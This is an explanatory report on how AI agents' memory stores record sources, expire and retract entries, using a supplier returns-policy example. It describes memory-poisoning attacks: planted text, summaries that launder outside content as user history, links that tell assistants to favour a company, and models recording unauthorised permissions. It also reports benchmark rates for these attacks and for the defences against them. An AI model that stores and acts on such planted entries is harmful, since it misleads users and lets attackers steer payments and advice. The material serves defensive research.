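# Tracing, expiring and retracting facts and learned rules in AI systems

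## What these systems store, and what it means to take an entry back

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, chooses a next step and carries it out through other software, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. The model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next, so many agents have a memory store, which is a database outside the model. The agent saves facts from web pages, documents and conversations there, along with lessons from its past work. In later sessions it looks up those entries and acts on them.

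Some entries are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Taking one back is hard because the agent may already have used it to write other entries, which do not change when the first one does. To retract entries properly, a system has to record where each one came from, how long it can be used, and which other entries depend on it. Database researchers have studied such records for a long time, but *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes how agents differ from classical databases. A classical database assumes a fixed set of fields and a writer that makes no errors, whereas in an agent a fallible language model writes the entries and has to work out from ordinary sentences what each fact is about.

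### From a web page to a stored rule

A language model receives text through its prompt, which is everything it reads before it answers. When the agent opens a web page, the page's text joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the output of any tools in the prompt. The model processes all of this as one sequence, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. The text is gone when the session ends, except for any the agent has written to the store.

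Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four routes by which that writing happens:

- The incoming text contains an explicit instruction to remember something, and the agent stores what the instruction dictates.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, for example to save relevant information, and the model judges each new piece of text against it.
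- The session closes or the prompt reaches its length limit, and the model condenses the history into a summary for the store. Engineers call this compaction.
- The agent finishes a task, recognises a procedure worth keeping, and writes it up as a reusable skill.

Except where there is an explicit instruction, the model's own judgement settles what goes in.

Many systems reduce a fact to a standard format before storing it. In Qin and Lu's design, the model turns a passage into keys and values, where each key names a subject and an attribute. A supplier's terms of sale might become "supplier return window = 60 days". The system uses the key to match later information to the entry it affects. But the model makes up keys as it goes, so it can store the same attribute under two names. A correction filed under one name then leaves the old value in place under the other.

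An agent can use stored facts to produce new entries, called derived entries. It condenses several facts into a summary, combines two into a conclusion, saves the result of a lookup for reuse, or writes itself a rule from how past tasks went. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a directed graph, in which an edge from u to v means that the system used u to produce v. It keeps these edges separate from links between entries on similar subjects, which help with searching but don't show whether one entry supports another.

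Whether an entry is a fact or a rule depends more on its use than on its wording. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the same text can describe the world on one occasion and serve as an instruction on another. The difference matters because, as Dash and colleagues note, stored procedures directly govern what the agent does, while stored facts only inform its reasoning.

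To retrieve entries, the system typically converts the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the entries whose embeddings are closest, and pastes their text into the prompt. Closeness shows that an entry is about the right subject but is no evidence that it still holds. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model receives only the text of each entry, while the timestamps and validity marks stay in the database. If the system retrieves two contradictory entries together, the prompt may not show which one is out of date.

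### The store and the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. They also carry knowledge, so a model can answer many questions without a memory store, but knowledge in the weights is much harder to edit. A store consists of separate entries, and a system can revise or version one of them without changing the model. Training spreads an experience across many weights. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning*, this makes the experience's scope difficult to localise and makes a single item substantially harder to expire, trace or delete than in an external store.

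Some agents nevertheless store experience in weights, through further training or through adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the model. Knowledge stored this way needs no retrieval step and may apply to cases beyond the one it was learned from. The survey distinguishes the two kinds of memory by where the information persists. A database sentence copied into the prompt therefore still counts as part of the database, while a fact learned in training counts as part of the weights, even after someone deletes the source document. An agent may hold the same fact in both places, in which case correcting the database leaves the copy in the weights unchanged.

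### The supplier's page

Suppose an online shop has a support agent, and one of the shop's suppliers publishes a page that gives a 60-day return window. The agent reads the page, and over the following weeks its memory store comes to hold five entries.

| Entry | Content | What it came from |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | This supplier takes returns within 60 days | The supplier's page |
| F2 | Order 17 reached the customer on 2 April | The shop's own records |
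| B1 | Order 17 is returnable | F1 and F2 |
| S1 | A summary of the supplier's return policy | F1 |
| R1 | "Approve this supplier's refunds up to 60 days" | Three accepted refunds, which the agent had approved on the strength of F1 |

F1 and F2 are fact entries. B1, S1 and R1 are derived entries, and R1 is also a learned rule. If F1 were true, B1 would hold until 1 June. On 10 May, 38 days after delivery, the supplier corrects the page to 30 days, which means the window for order 17 closed on 2 May.

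"Corrects" implies that the earlier source was wrong, but two sources can also disagree because the world has changed or because they describe different circumstances (60 days for trade customers, say, and 30 for everyone else). Each case calls for a different response. Valid time and recorded time help to distinguish error from change. An entry's valid time is the period during which the statement was true in the world, and its recorded time is when the system stored it. If the supplier had offered 60 days and then cut the window on 10 May, F1's valid time would have ended that day, and a customer who bought in April might still have a claim under the old terms. In the example, the 60 was a mistake, so F1 has a recorded time but was never true.

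### Five things that can happen to F1

The same entry can drop out of use in several ways, and the words for them are easy to run together.

| Operation | What it does to F1 | Does it need a new value? |
|---|---|---|
| Supersede | A newer value, 30 days, takes its place as the current one | Yes |
| Expire | The system stops using it because its permitted age has run out (14 days since the last reading of the page, for instance), whether or not it is false | No |
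| Retract | The system stops relying on it because it was wrong, or because its support has gone | No, though one may follow |
| Soft revocation | F1 stays in the store with a mark that it is invalid | No |
| Delete | The content of F1 leaves storage | No |

"Supersede", "expire" and "retract" describe why the agent stops using F1, while "soft revocation" and "deletion" describe what happens to the record afterwards. On 10 May the agent has grounds to retract F1, because it was wrong, and to supersede it, because the page has a better figure. It can do both by soft-revoking the record or by deleting it.

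The old record is worth keeping because an entry can be false about the present and still be the right answer to a question about the past. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) bases its whole design on separating what an agent stores from what it uses for a given answer. If a customer complains in June that the agent promised 60 days, the shop will want to see that the agent had F1 stored at the time, and where it came from. Soft revocation preserves this evidence, which deletion would destroy, but the revocation mark does nothing unless the retrieval step checks it.

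### Retraction without a replacement

Suppose instead that the supplier had taken the page down on 10 May without publishing a new figure. F1 would lose its support, and there would be no new value to replace it. A store that can change an entry only by writing a new value under the same key has no way to record this. It can keep the 60, store a guess, or store "unknown", which retrieval will then return as another fact about the supplier.

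This limit is built into the definitions of some recent mechanisms. The supersede operator in *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for long-running agents, works on a pair of entries, so it cannot apply when there is no newer entry. The two entries must be close in meaning, a simple detector must flag a conflict between them, and at least two of three model judgements must be that the newer replaces the older. In Li and Li's design, an older fact is marked "superseded" only when an active entry occupies the same slot, defined by subject, relation and scope. An older fact without such a replacement drops out of the material for that answer, but the original observation stays in the archive and is not marked as withdrawn, so a later question could bring the 60 days back as a current fact.

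Logicians settled the distinction in the 1980s. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of belief revision, lists three basic operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* defines them on a set of beliefs K and a sentence p. Expansion adds p and removes nothing. Contraction removes p and adds nothing, so the result, written K ÷ p, is a subset of K that does not contain p. Revision adds p and removes other sentences to keep the set consistent. Writing F1 for the first time is an expansion, superseding it with 30 days is a revision, and retracting it when the page has vanished is a contraction. An update-only store has no contraction operation.

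Storing the opposite of a retracted entry would be a mistake. *REMM* (2026) describes a memory design for robots that handle objects. The robot has a record that an object is in a bowl and another record of where the bowl is, and it infers the object's location from the two. If the first record is retracted, the inferred location loses its support, but the robot has not learned where the object has gone. The same applies to B1. If the supplier's page disappears, "order 17 is returnable" loses its support, but "order 17 is not returnable" does not follow, so the agent has to find out the terms.

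Qin and Lu give their system separate operations for these cases. "Accept" installs a new value and marks the old one as superseded. "Reject" marks the old value as wrong, with or without a new one. "Revoke" withdraws the current value and leaves a tombstone, a small record of the withdrawal. The system then restores the value that the withdrawn one had replaced, or leaves the slot empty if there was none. In their example, a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, the user later retracts the increase as an error, and the system follows a stored link back to $30,000. A store that overwrites old values would have lost the $30,000 figure. Restoring the old value is right when the withdrawn update was a mistake. It looks riskier in a case like the vanished page. If F1 had replaced last year's figure of, say, 45 days, nobody would have confirmed that older figure recently, and an empty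 slot would be safer.

### What has to change on 10 May

In the example as it stands, the page has been corrected and the new figure is 30 days. The cascade consists of F1 and the entries the system reaches by following dependency edges from it, which are B1, S1 and R1.

- F1 gives way to a new entry with 30 days and, under soft revocation, stays in the store with a mark that it was wrong.
- F2 stays as it is. The delivery date never depended on the supplier's terms.
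- B1 has to go, and the agent has to work out the answer again from the new figure and F2. This time order 17 is eight days outside the window.
- S1 needs rewriting. If it also covers matters such as return postage, those parts may still be good.
- R1 has to stop applying at once. The three refunds did happen and their records stay, but they are weak evidence for the rule: the agent approved them because of F1, and if all three fell within 30 days of delivery they never tested the longer window.

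A careless correction is most likely to miss R1, because it came from the agent's own experience and its text doesn't mention the supplier's page. The edge back to F1 exists only if the system recorded what it based those refund approvals on when it made them. (Truth maintenance systems, a family of reasoning programs from the 1970s and 1980s, kept such justifications for every conclusion.) If the shop corrects F1 but not R1, the next prompt may contain both a 30-day policy and an instruction to approve refunds up to 60 days.

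Traces of an entry can also survive its removal in raw conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent drew, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). Some of these should keep the trace, such as audit records, which would be useless without a record of F1. The others can bring the 60 days back into use.

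Some effects also lie outside the store. Retracting F1 does not recover a refund that the agent has already paid on day 45 of another order, or undo an email that promised a customer 60 days. The memory system can at most help the shop find those cases, so that a person can decide whether to reclaim the money, honour the promise or absorb the loss.

### Where bad entries come from

F1 was an honest error. The supplier published the wrong number, and the agent copied it faithfully. The agent can also introduce errors itself by misreading a page, storing something the model made up, treating a lucky success as a general method, or applying a temporary condition long after it has passed. A rule can also become wrong without any fact being false, for instance when the shop changes its refund software and a stored procedure no longer matches it.

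The other origin is memory poisoning, in which an attacker causes the system to store false or harmful entries that affect its later behaviour. In the setting that Dash and colleagues study, the attacker has no access to the store, so he places text in a web page, email or document that the agent will read during ordinary work, and the agent itself writes the entry. A poisoned entry stays in the store after one successful write and can affect the agent even when the original text is gone, whereas an ordinary prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in the text an agent reads, must be present each time to take effect.

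The two kinds look alike once stored, and both can gather false support. Each refund the agent approves under R1 adds an accepted refund to the record, which then looks like more evidence for R1. Dash and colleagues describe the same loop in agents that refine their own procedures, where each error-free run of a poisoned skill counts as a validation.

A poisoned entry is harder to clean up than an accidental error, however. A supplier who finds a typo will usually fix the page, and the agent may notice the change, but an attacker won't send a correction. A poisoned entry also casts doubt on everything else the agent took from the same source, and nobody can list those entries unless the system recorded the source of each one when writing it.

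## Recording where each entry came from

A system has to record an entry's source when it writes the entry, because a source such as a web page may change within a month and the entry's wording seldom shows where it came from. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers have to start by storing provenance with the entry and cannot rely on protection added at retrieval time alone. Dash and colleagues see no robust mechanism for this in current agents.

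### The record for F1 and R1

Suppose the shop's agent read the supplier's page on 28 March and wrote R1 on 25 April. Full records for the two entries might look like this.

| Field | F1 (60-day returns) | R1 (approve refunds up to 60 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The supplier's returns page | None outside the shop; the agent's refund log |
| Content hash and saved copy | Hash of the page text, with a copy of the page | Hashes of three log records, with copies |
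| Fetch time | 28 March, 09:14 | 25 April, 17:30 (when the agent read the log) |
| Valid time | Start unknown, no end given | Unknown; no longer than the terms in F1 |
| Recorded time | 28 March, 09:20 | 25 April, 17:32 |
| Quoted passage | "We accept returns within 60 days of delivery" | The log lines for the three accepted refunds |
| Extracting model and prompt version | Model A, fact prompt 4 | Model A, lesson prompt 2 |
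| Dependency edges | From the saved copy | From the three refund records together, each of which has an edge from F1 |
| Authority of the source | External web page | External web page, because the approvals relied on F1 |
| Scope of permitted use | Answering questions about this supplier | Suggesting refund decisions for this supplier, which a person confirms |

The address proves little without the saved copy, because anyone who follows F1's address after 10 May finds 30 days and no trace of the 60. The hash is a short code computed from the page's text. Any change to the text changes the code, so the system can detect a change without comparing two pages word by word. The change may be only a new advertisement, so the quoted passage helps to show whether the relevant sentence is still there. The passage also separates the supplier's mistakes from the agent's. For example, if the saved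 page gave 30 days all along, the agent misread it.

Fetch time and recorded time can be far apart. An agent that reads a supplier's page on Monday and writes its notes when the session closes on Friday may store terms that the supplier changed on Wednesday. Valid time is often unknown, since few pages state when their terms took effect. Leaving it blank is then better than copying the fetch date, which a later reader could mistake for a date the supplier gave.

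The model and prompt version identify entries that were made the same way, so if a developer discovers that fact prompt 4 misreads tables, the shop can list every entry it produced. The last two fields, authority and scope, limit what the agent may do with an entry, and they matter most when the entry turns out to be false.

Working systems may keep much less than this. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source memory system with four provenance fields: the agent that wrote the entry, the protocol it used, its trust score at the time, and a history of changes. The shop could use those fields to find everything that one agent wrote, but not everything that came from one supplier's page, because none of them holds a source address.

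The software around the model should fill in most of the fields, because it can record which address it fetched and when. The model is unreliable at telling apart the sources of the text in its prompt, which Dash and colleagues list as a separate vulnerability. Models also make sourcing errors in their finished answers. In a 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news, and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or wrong attributions, in 31% of them. The study covered news answers rather than memory entries, and the assistants have changed since, but a store that relies on the model to name its sources is exposed to the same kind of error.

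The quoted passage is an exception because the model has to choose it. The software can at least search the saved copy for those exact words. This search catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the claim they're attached to.

### How an entry came about, and what supports it

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for provenance records in 2013. Lin and colleagues recommend the model, called PROV, as a format for memory stores. It has three basic types:

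- An entity is a thing, such as the saved page or F1.
- An activity is something that happens over a period and uses or generates entities, such as the extraction on 28 March.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility, so the word is broader here than "AI agent". The supplier is responsible for the page, and the shop's AI system for the extraction, on the shop's behalf.

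In these terms, the extraction used the saved copy and generated F1. The extraction has its own record, so a developer who finds that it went wrong can look up everything else it generated.

A history of this kind shows how an entry came about, but not whether the inputs justified it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, on this difference. They point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. When the agent wrote B1 ("order 17 is returnable"), its prompt may have contained F1, F2 and a page about postage. All three could have influenced the wording, but only F1 and F2 support the conclusion. If the system records everything in the prompt as a source, each change to the postage page casts doubt on B1. If it records only what the model cites, it may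 miss a real source. For uncertain cases, Wang and colleagues add a "candidate" link, which marks a possible contribution without counting it as support.

In 2001, Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan gave the names why-provenance and where-provenance to two ways of tracing a database query's result back to its source data. Suppose a query Q on a database D returns a row t. A subset W of D is a witness for t if running Q on W alone still returns t. The why-provenance of t is its collection of witnesses, which one can usually reduce to the minimal ones, from which nothing can be removed without losing t. Where-provenance applies to a single value in t and identifies the place in D from which Q copied it.

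R1's why-provenance and where-provenance differ. Its why-provenance is the three accepted refunds, while the where-provenance of the number 60 leads to F1 and then to one sentence on the supplier's page. A search for everything that copied its number from that sentence would find R1 on 10 May, even though the rule's immediate evidence is the agent's own experience. The analogy with databases is limited because a program can test which subsets are witnesses only if the query gives the same result every time. A language model may answer differently on each run, so the system has to store its best estimate of the grouping.

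### Joint support, alternatives and copies

A flat list of sources hides that grouping. Suppose the shop also held a signed contract with a 60-day window. F1 would then have two sources, the page and the contract, and either would be enough. B1 also has two sources, F1 and F2, but it needs both. Written as sets of witnesses:

- F1: {page}, {contract}
- B1: {F1, F2}

The two entries look alike if their sources are stored as flat lists, because each has two. But if the supplier withdraws the page, the contract still supports F1, while if F1 is retracted, B1 must be retracted too. A record therefore has to store sets of sources, where any one set is enough to support the entry, but every source in that set is needed.

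The number of sets also overstates the support if one source copied another. Suppose the contract were replaced by a price-comparison site that copied its 60-day figure from the supplier. The correction of 10 May would then remove the basis for both. Matching hashes reveal a word-for-word copy, but detecting a reworded one requires a record of where the comparison site got its figure. A summary such as S1 creates the same problem inside the store, because it repeats F1 without adding evidence.

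Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured what happens when a system counts copies as independent support. In the paper's design, a value from an untrusted source can drive an action if two independent trusted sources confirm it. Sources are independent if they have separate identities and administrators and share no upstream data. In a test on three models, an attacker controlled two trusted sources with a common upstream. The attack succeeded in 67% of cases against a monitor that only counted sources, and never against one that checked for the shared upstream. When the two compromised sources were independent, the rate stayed at 67% even with the check, until the monitor required three sources. The check also works only if someone has recorded the common upstream, and Louck lists undiscovered dependencies among the remaining risks.

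### How summaries lose an entry's origin

An agent can lose even a careful record of sources when it consolidates its memory. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), provenance is usually the first thing lost when many sourced entries are merged into one unsourced summary. If the agent merges the supplier's page with the shop's own refund guidelines, the summary may read "our refund window for this supplier is 60 days", which a later reader would take for shop policy.

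*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this change of apparent origin "laundering" and measures how often it happens. Six open-weight models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, condensed what an agent had seen into memories. On malicious cases built from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. An ordinary request for a summary can therefore be enough to lose the source. However, the models were small and the prompt asked for helpful memories without asking for sources, so these rates come from a careless setup and may not hold for the best current models.

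Memory entries can be wrong about permissions even without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models writing to memory recorded permissions nobody had granted, even in harmless runs. It also cites a case in which consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on who could act on it.

### Fixing authority when the entry is written

One remedy is to keep the entry's authority outside the text, where no summary can rewrite it. Xu and colleagues rank sources in six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Their rule for a claim q in a memory m is

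authority(q, m) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q,

unless the platform has recorded a specific approval that raises it. The software reads the level from its own metadata, so the words "user-confirmed" inside an entry have no effect. It then compares the level with the risk of the proposed action. External material is enough for reading, but a payment requires a user's confirmation. Under this rule R1 could not have triggered a refund by itself. The agent would have had to ask a person, who might well have agreed, since the supplier's page did give 60 days.

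*ClawMMU* (2026), a memory design for agents, applies the same minimum to derived entries and allows each one to be used only where all of its inputs may be used. It also counts the model as an input with the lowest authority, because text planted in the prompt can influence what the model writes. An entry written by the model therefore stays at the level of evidence until the owner approves it, either individually or in advance.

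Giving an entry the minimum trust level of its sources is imprecise when those sources differ in trust. If S1 combined the supplier's page with the shop's contract, a single label would lower the contract terms to the trust level of a web page. Xu and colleagues label each claim separately, which keeps the contract terms at their proper level but requires a link from every claim to its source. Where the match is ambiguous, the system uses the least trusted candidate.

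Louck tested the approach more widely, on eight models from six companies. A monitor assigns each entry an origin based on the channel it arrived through. Entries from the user or an authenticated tool can drive consequential actions such as payments, entries that the agent wrote itself can only inform decisions, and entries from untrusted outside sources can do neither. Anything derived from untrusted text is also untrusted. A consequential action that relies on such text needs either two independent trusted sources or a fresh, single-use authorisation from the user for that exact action. The tests included both direct attacks and laundered ones, in which the agent had summarised the untrusted text, a trusted tool had repeated it, or several planted entries had imitated a consensus.

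| What the defence relies on | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate but uncorroborated actions that ran without asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| How trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Derivation links to untrusted sources | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Controls within one session, assuming clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
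| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow largely from the design, because the monitor applies a fixed rule and the experiment gave it correct labels. Louck also built the competing defences. The failures in the other rows are more informative. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) likewise reports that planted text can get a high trust score by sounding confident, and recommends capping that score by the entry's provenance. Louck's monitor also worked over Mem0, a memory framework that rewrites text as it stores it. Attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without the monitor and in none with it, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through either way. The labels survived the rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own log.

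The version of derivation links in the table allowed an action whenever it found no clear link to an untrusted source, and a paraphrase often hid the link. Louck also tested a stricter version on three models, which blocked every action whose provenance was unclear, including legitimate ones. It stopped the attacks that used summaries, but 74% of those that passed through a trusted tool still succeeded. Systems that rely on dependency edges should never treat a missing edge as proof of a clean origin, and they should record edges when they write an entry instead of inferring them later from the text.

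### What a signature proves

The labels themselves need protection from anyone who can write to the database. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proposes that a trusted server sign every legitimate entry. The signature is a code computed from the entry's text, the session's identifier and the time of writing, together with a secret key:

tag = HMAC(key; text, session, time)

HMAC is a standard method for computing such codes. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code, and any change to an entry's text, session or time makes its code invalid. The retrieval step ignores entries whose codes don't match. The system must keep the key safe, and replacing the key invalidates all earlier entries unless someone signs them again.

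Sharma tested the scheme on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies. When an attacker inserted false policies directly into the database, 93% to 100% of the attacks succeeded without signatures, and none succeeded with them. But when the false policies came in through a legitimate user's session, the server signed them like any others, and 93% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded with signatures alone.

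Sharma adds a vote to limit the damage from signed falsehoods. The system answers the question five times, each time using a few randomly chosen entries from those it retrieved. A judge model gives a separate verdict on each answer, and the system returns an answer that received the most common verdict. Attacks succeeded in 8% of trials when the store held one false entry and 20 genuine ones, and in 92.7% when it held three false entries and ten genuine ones. The vote protects a store in which most of the relevant entries are sound, and it takes about ten model calls per question.

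*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves that an authorised component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. F1 would have a valid signature on 28 March, when it was already wrong, and would still have one after 10 May, when the supplier had corrected the page. Its origin label would also be accurate throughout. Louck's monitor would restrict refunds based on F1 but would not stop the agent from telling a customer that the window is 60 days, because by design it does not restrict ordinary answers. Signatures and origin labels help the shop to find F1 and limit the actions it can trigger, but they give the shop no reason to doubt it.

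### How often planted text reaches the store

Another approach would be to screen text before the agent stores it. Dash and colleagues tested this with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case gives the agent an ordinary task that involves planted content. After the task, a model checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's message. The agent then gets a related question in a new session, to test whether the entry affects its behaviour. The researchers ran two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B.

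The table gives the share of attacks that reached the store and then, out of those, the share that influenced the later session.

| Class of attack | Write channel | OpenClaw: stored, then influential | HERMES: stored, then influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.25%, 44.23% | 42.67%, 86.33% |
| Command that takes effect after an ordinary reply from the user | Explicit instruction | 67.89%, 13.79% | 76.00%, 92.76% |
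| Repetition that makes a message look important | Session summary | 45.10%, 11.31% | 85.17%, 69.86% |
| False fact that fits the agent's rules for what to save | Standing policy | 8.33%, 5.93% | 64.50%, 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.67%, 11.72% | 73.33%, 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a task that the agent saves as a skill | Skill writing | Not applicable | 58.33%, 61.67% |
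| Average | | 34.25%, 17.40% | 66.67%, 64.70% |

The study's average success rate of 50.46% is the mean of the two agents' storage rates. It counts an attack as successful once the message is in memory, even if the message never affects anything. For the conditional commands, multiplying the two shares gives a complete attack in about 70% of cases on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Both agents used the same model, so the comparison is better evidence about memory design than about how vulnerable AI agents are in general. Many cases also supplied the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted, a label that real web pages and emails don't have.

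The four defences were filters designed against prompt injection. The best of them, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model and caught 67.67% of the attacks while flagging 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 38.33%, with almost no false alarms. CommandSans caught 52.33% but also flagged 45% of harmless texts, and DataFilter flagged more harmless texts than attacks. Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory attacks modestly improved two and made PromptArmor slightly worse. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 42.50% of those that looked like plain facts, past experiences or procedures. A filter that sees only the text has little evidence for telling a false returns policy from a true one.

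### Recommendations planted through web links

Companies already try to plant entries in assistants' memories for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request. The request asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminals. The report's summary gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, while the detailed account gives exactly 50 and "more than a dozen".

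These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the message or changed a recommendation because of it. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot.

The method also exposes a gap in labelling by channel. The request arrives in the box where the user normally types, so a monitor like Louck's could give it the user's authority. The monitor's record would need to distinguish words the user typed from words a link filled in. MPBench leaves this case out because it assumes the attacker cannot send messages through the user's channel.

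The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, misreports Microsoft's figures. According to its AI-generated summary, "over 50 companies" are implicated, but Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies. Either the model or the article it worked from confused prompts with companies. An agent that stored this number from the OECD's page could record a correct address, a matching hash, an exact quotation and a reputable publisher. To find the mistake, it would need an edge that leads past the summary to Microsoft's own report.

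## Setting expiry dates and checking entries before use

A provenance record does not flag entries that may have become outdated, so the system also needs a policy for when to stop using an entry or reread its source.

| Policy | What it costs | Which errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime: every entry expires at the same age | Very little to run, but the agent loses entries that were still good | Facts that change before their lifetime ends |
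| Lifetime set by how fast the source changes | An estimate of each source's rate of change, and regular refetching | Changes between two fetches |
| Check at each use | A look at the source every time, and some delay | Claims that the source gets wrong or doesn't fully support |
| Eviction by usefulness: a full store drops its lowest-scoring entries | A score for every entry | False entries that the agent uses often and with apparent success |

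None of these policies would have caught F1 before 10 May, because the supplier's own page gave 60 days until then and rereading it would have confirmed this. The policies can only limit how long the agent keeps using the 60-day figure after the page changed to 30.

### The same lifetime for every entry

According to *AMV-L* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, most agent frameworks delete entries at a fixed age, called the time-to-live. This is easy to implement and reason about, but it ignores how useful an entry is. If the whole store has one setting, a supplier's postal address expires as quickly as its stock levels.

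Suppose the shop gave F1 a lifetime of 14 days, and the agent reread the page whenever F1 expired. It would have read the page on 28 March, 11 April, 25 April and 9 May. The supplier made the correction on 10 May, so the agent would have kept the 60 until 23 May. A shorter lifetime would reduce this delay, but the agent would fetch the page more often, mostly without finding anything new.

Derived entries can outlive the fact they came from. With a 28-day lifetime, F1 would expire on 25 April, the day the agent wrote R1, but R1 would then get its own 28 days. The 60 would stay in use until 23 May without anyone rereading the page. To prevent this, the system can give a derived entry the earliest expiry date among the entries it needs, if it has stored the dependency edges.

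Some entries are true only until a known date. If the supplier offers free return postage until 31 May, the entry should expire that night, whatever its age. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) points out that Mem0 has no expiry of this kind, and links this to a staleness rate of 33% in one of its tests. It also criticises an older system, MemoryBank, for applying the same forgetting curve to every kind of fact.

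### A lifetime based on how fast the source changes

Search engines have the same problem on a larger scale, because they keep copies of pages that other people change without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assumed that each page changes at random, with an average of λ changes per day. The probability that a page is still unchanged t days after the last fetch is then e^(−λt).

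If the crawler (the program that fetches the pages) returns every I days, this probability starts at 1 after each fetch and falls until the next one. Its average over the interval is the share of the time during which the copy is current:

F = (1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Cho and Garcia-Molina call this share "freshness". For a page that changes every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day, and the formula gives the following values.

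| Refetch interval | Fetches per year | Share of the time the copy is current | Chance that it is still current just before the next fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 13 | 65% | 39% |
| 14 days | 26 | 80% | 63% |
| 7 days | 52 | 89% | 79% |
| 1 day | 365 | 98% | 97% |

An entry that the agent never rechecks therefore has a 39% chance of being unchanged on day 28. The 65% is higher because it is an average over the whole period, including the early days when the copy was almost certainly good. Regular spacing also raises the average. If the fetches came at random moments, still 28 days apart on average, it would be 1/(1 + λI), or 52%.

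These figures assume that changes occur independently and at a steady average rate, and that every fetch succeeds. They also count a page that changes back as changed, although the old copy would be right again. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested whether pages change at random in this way by fetching about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every 10 days on average, the intervals between changes matched the model well. Daily visits were too infrequent to show the pattern of faster changes, and four months was too short for slow ones. Cho and Garcia-Molina also acknowledge that pages updated on a regular timetable may not fit the model. For example, if a supplier revises its terms every 1 January, a fixed expiry date of 31 December would work better than any average rate.

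The data are old, but the model is still in use. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) says the most standard assumption in this field is that changes happen independently and at random.

For a memory store, the more serious difficulty is that the formula applies to the whole page, while the agent uses only one sentence from it. A page may change every month because of its advertisements, while its returns policy changes every two years. At the policy's rate of change, refetching every 28 days keeps F1 current 98% of the time. Because F1's provenance record quotes the relevant passage, the system can count only changes to that passage. But an agent that has read a page only once has no rate to use, so it must start with a guess based on the kind of fact.

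An agent that follows thousands of pages also has to decide how to divide its fetches among them. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting every page equally often always gives higher average freshness than visiting pages in proportion to how often they change. In their example, five pages change once, twice, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five fetches a day. Average freshness is highest when it fetches the pages 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day, respectively. It never fetches the fastest-changing page, because a copy of that page goes out of date almost at once and the same fetch keeps a slower page current for longer. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) also notes this surprising feature of the best schedule.

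This calculation treats every page as equally important, but a shop would give more weight to a refund window than to a supplier's opening hours. An agent that stops rechecking a page can avoid keeping a stale copy by storing only the address and looking up the value, such as a stock level or an exchange rate, when it needs it.

### Checking at each use in GitHub Copilot

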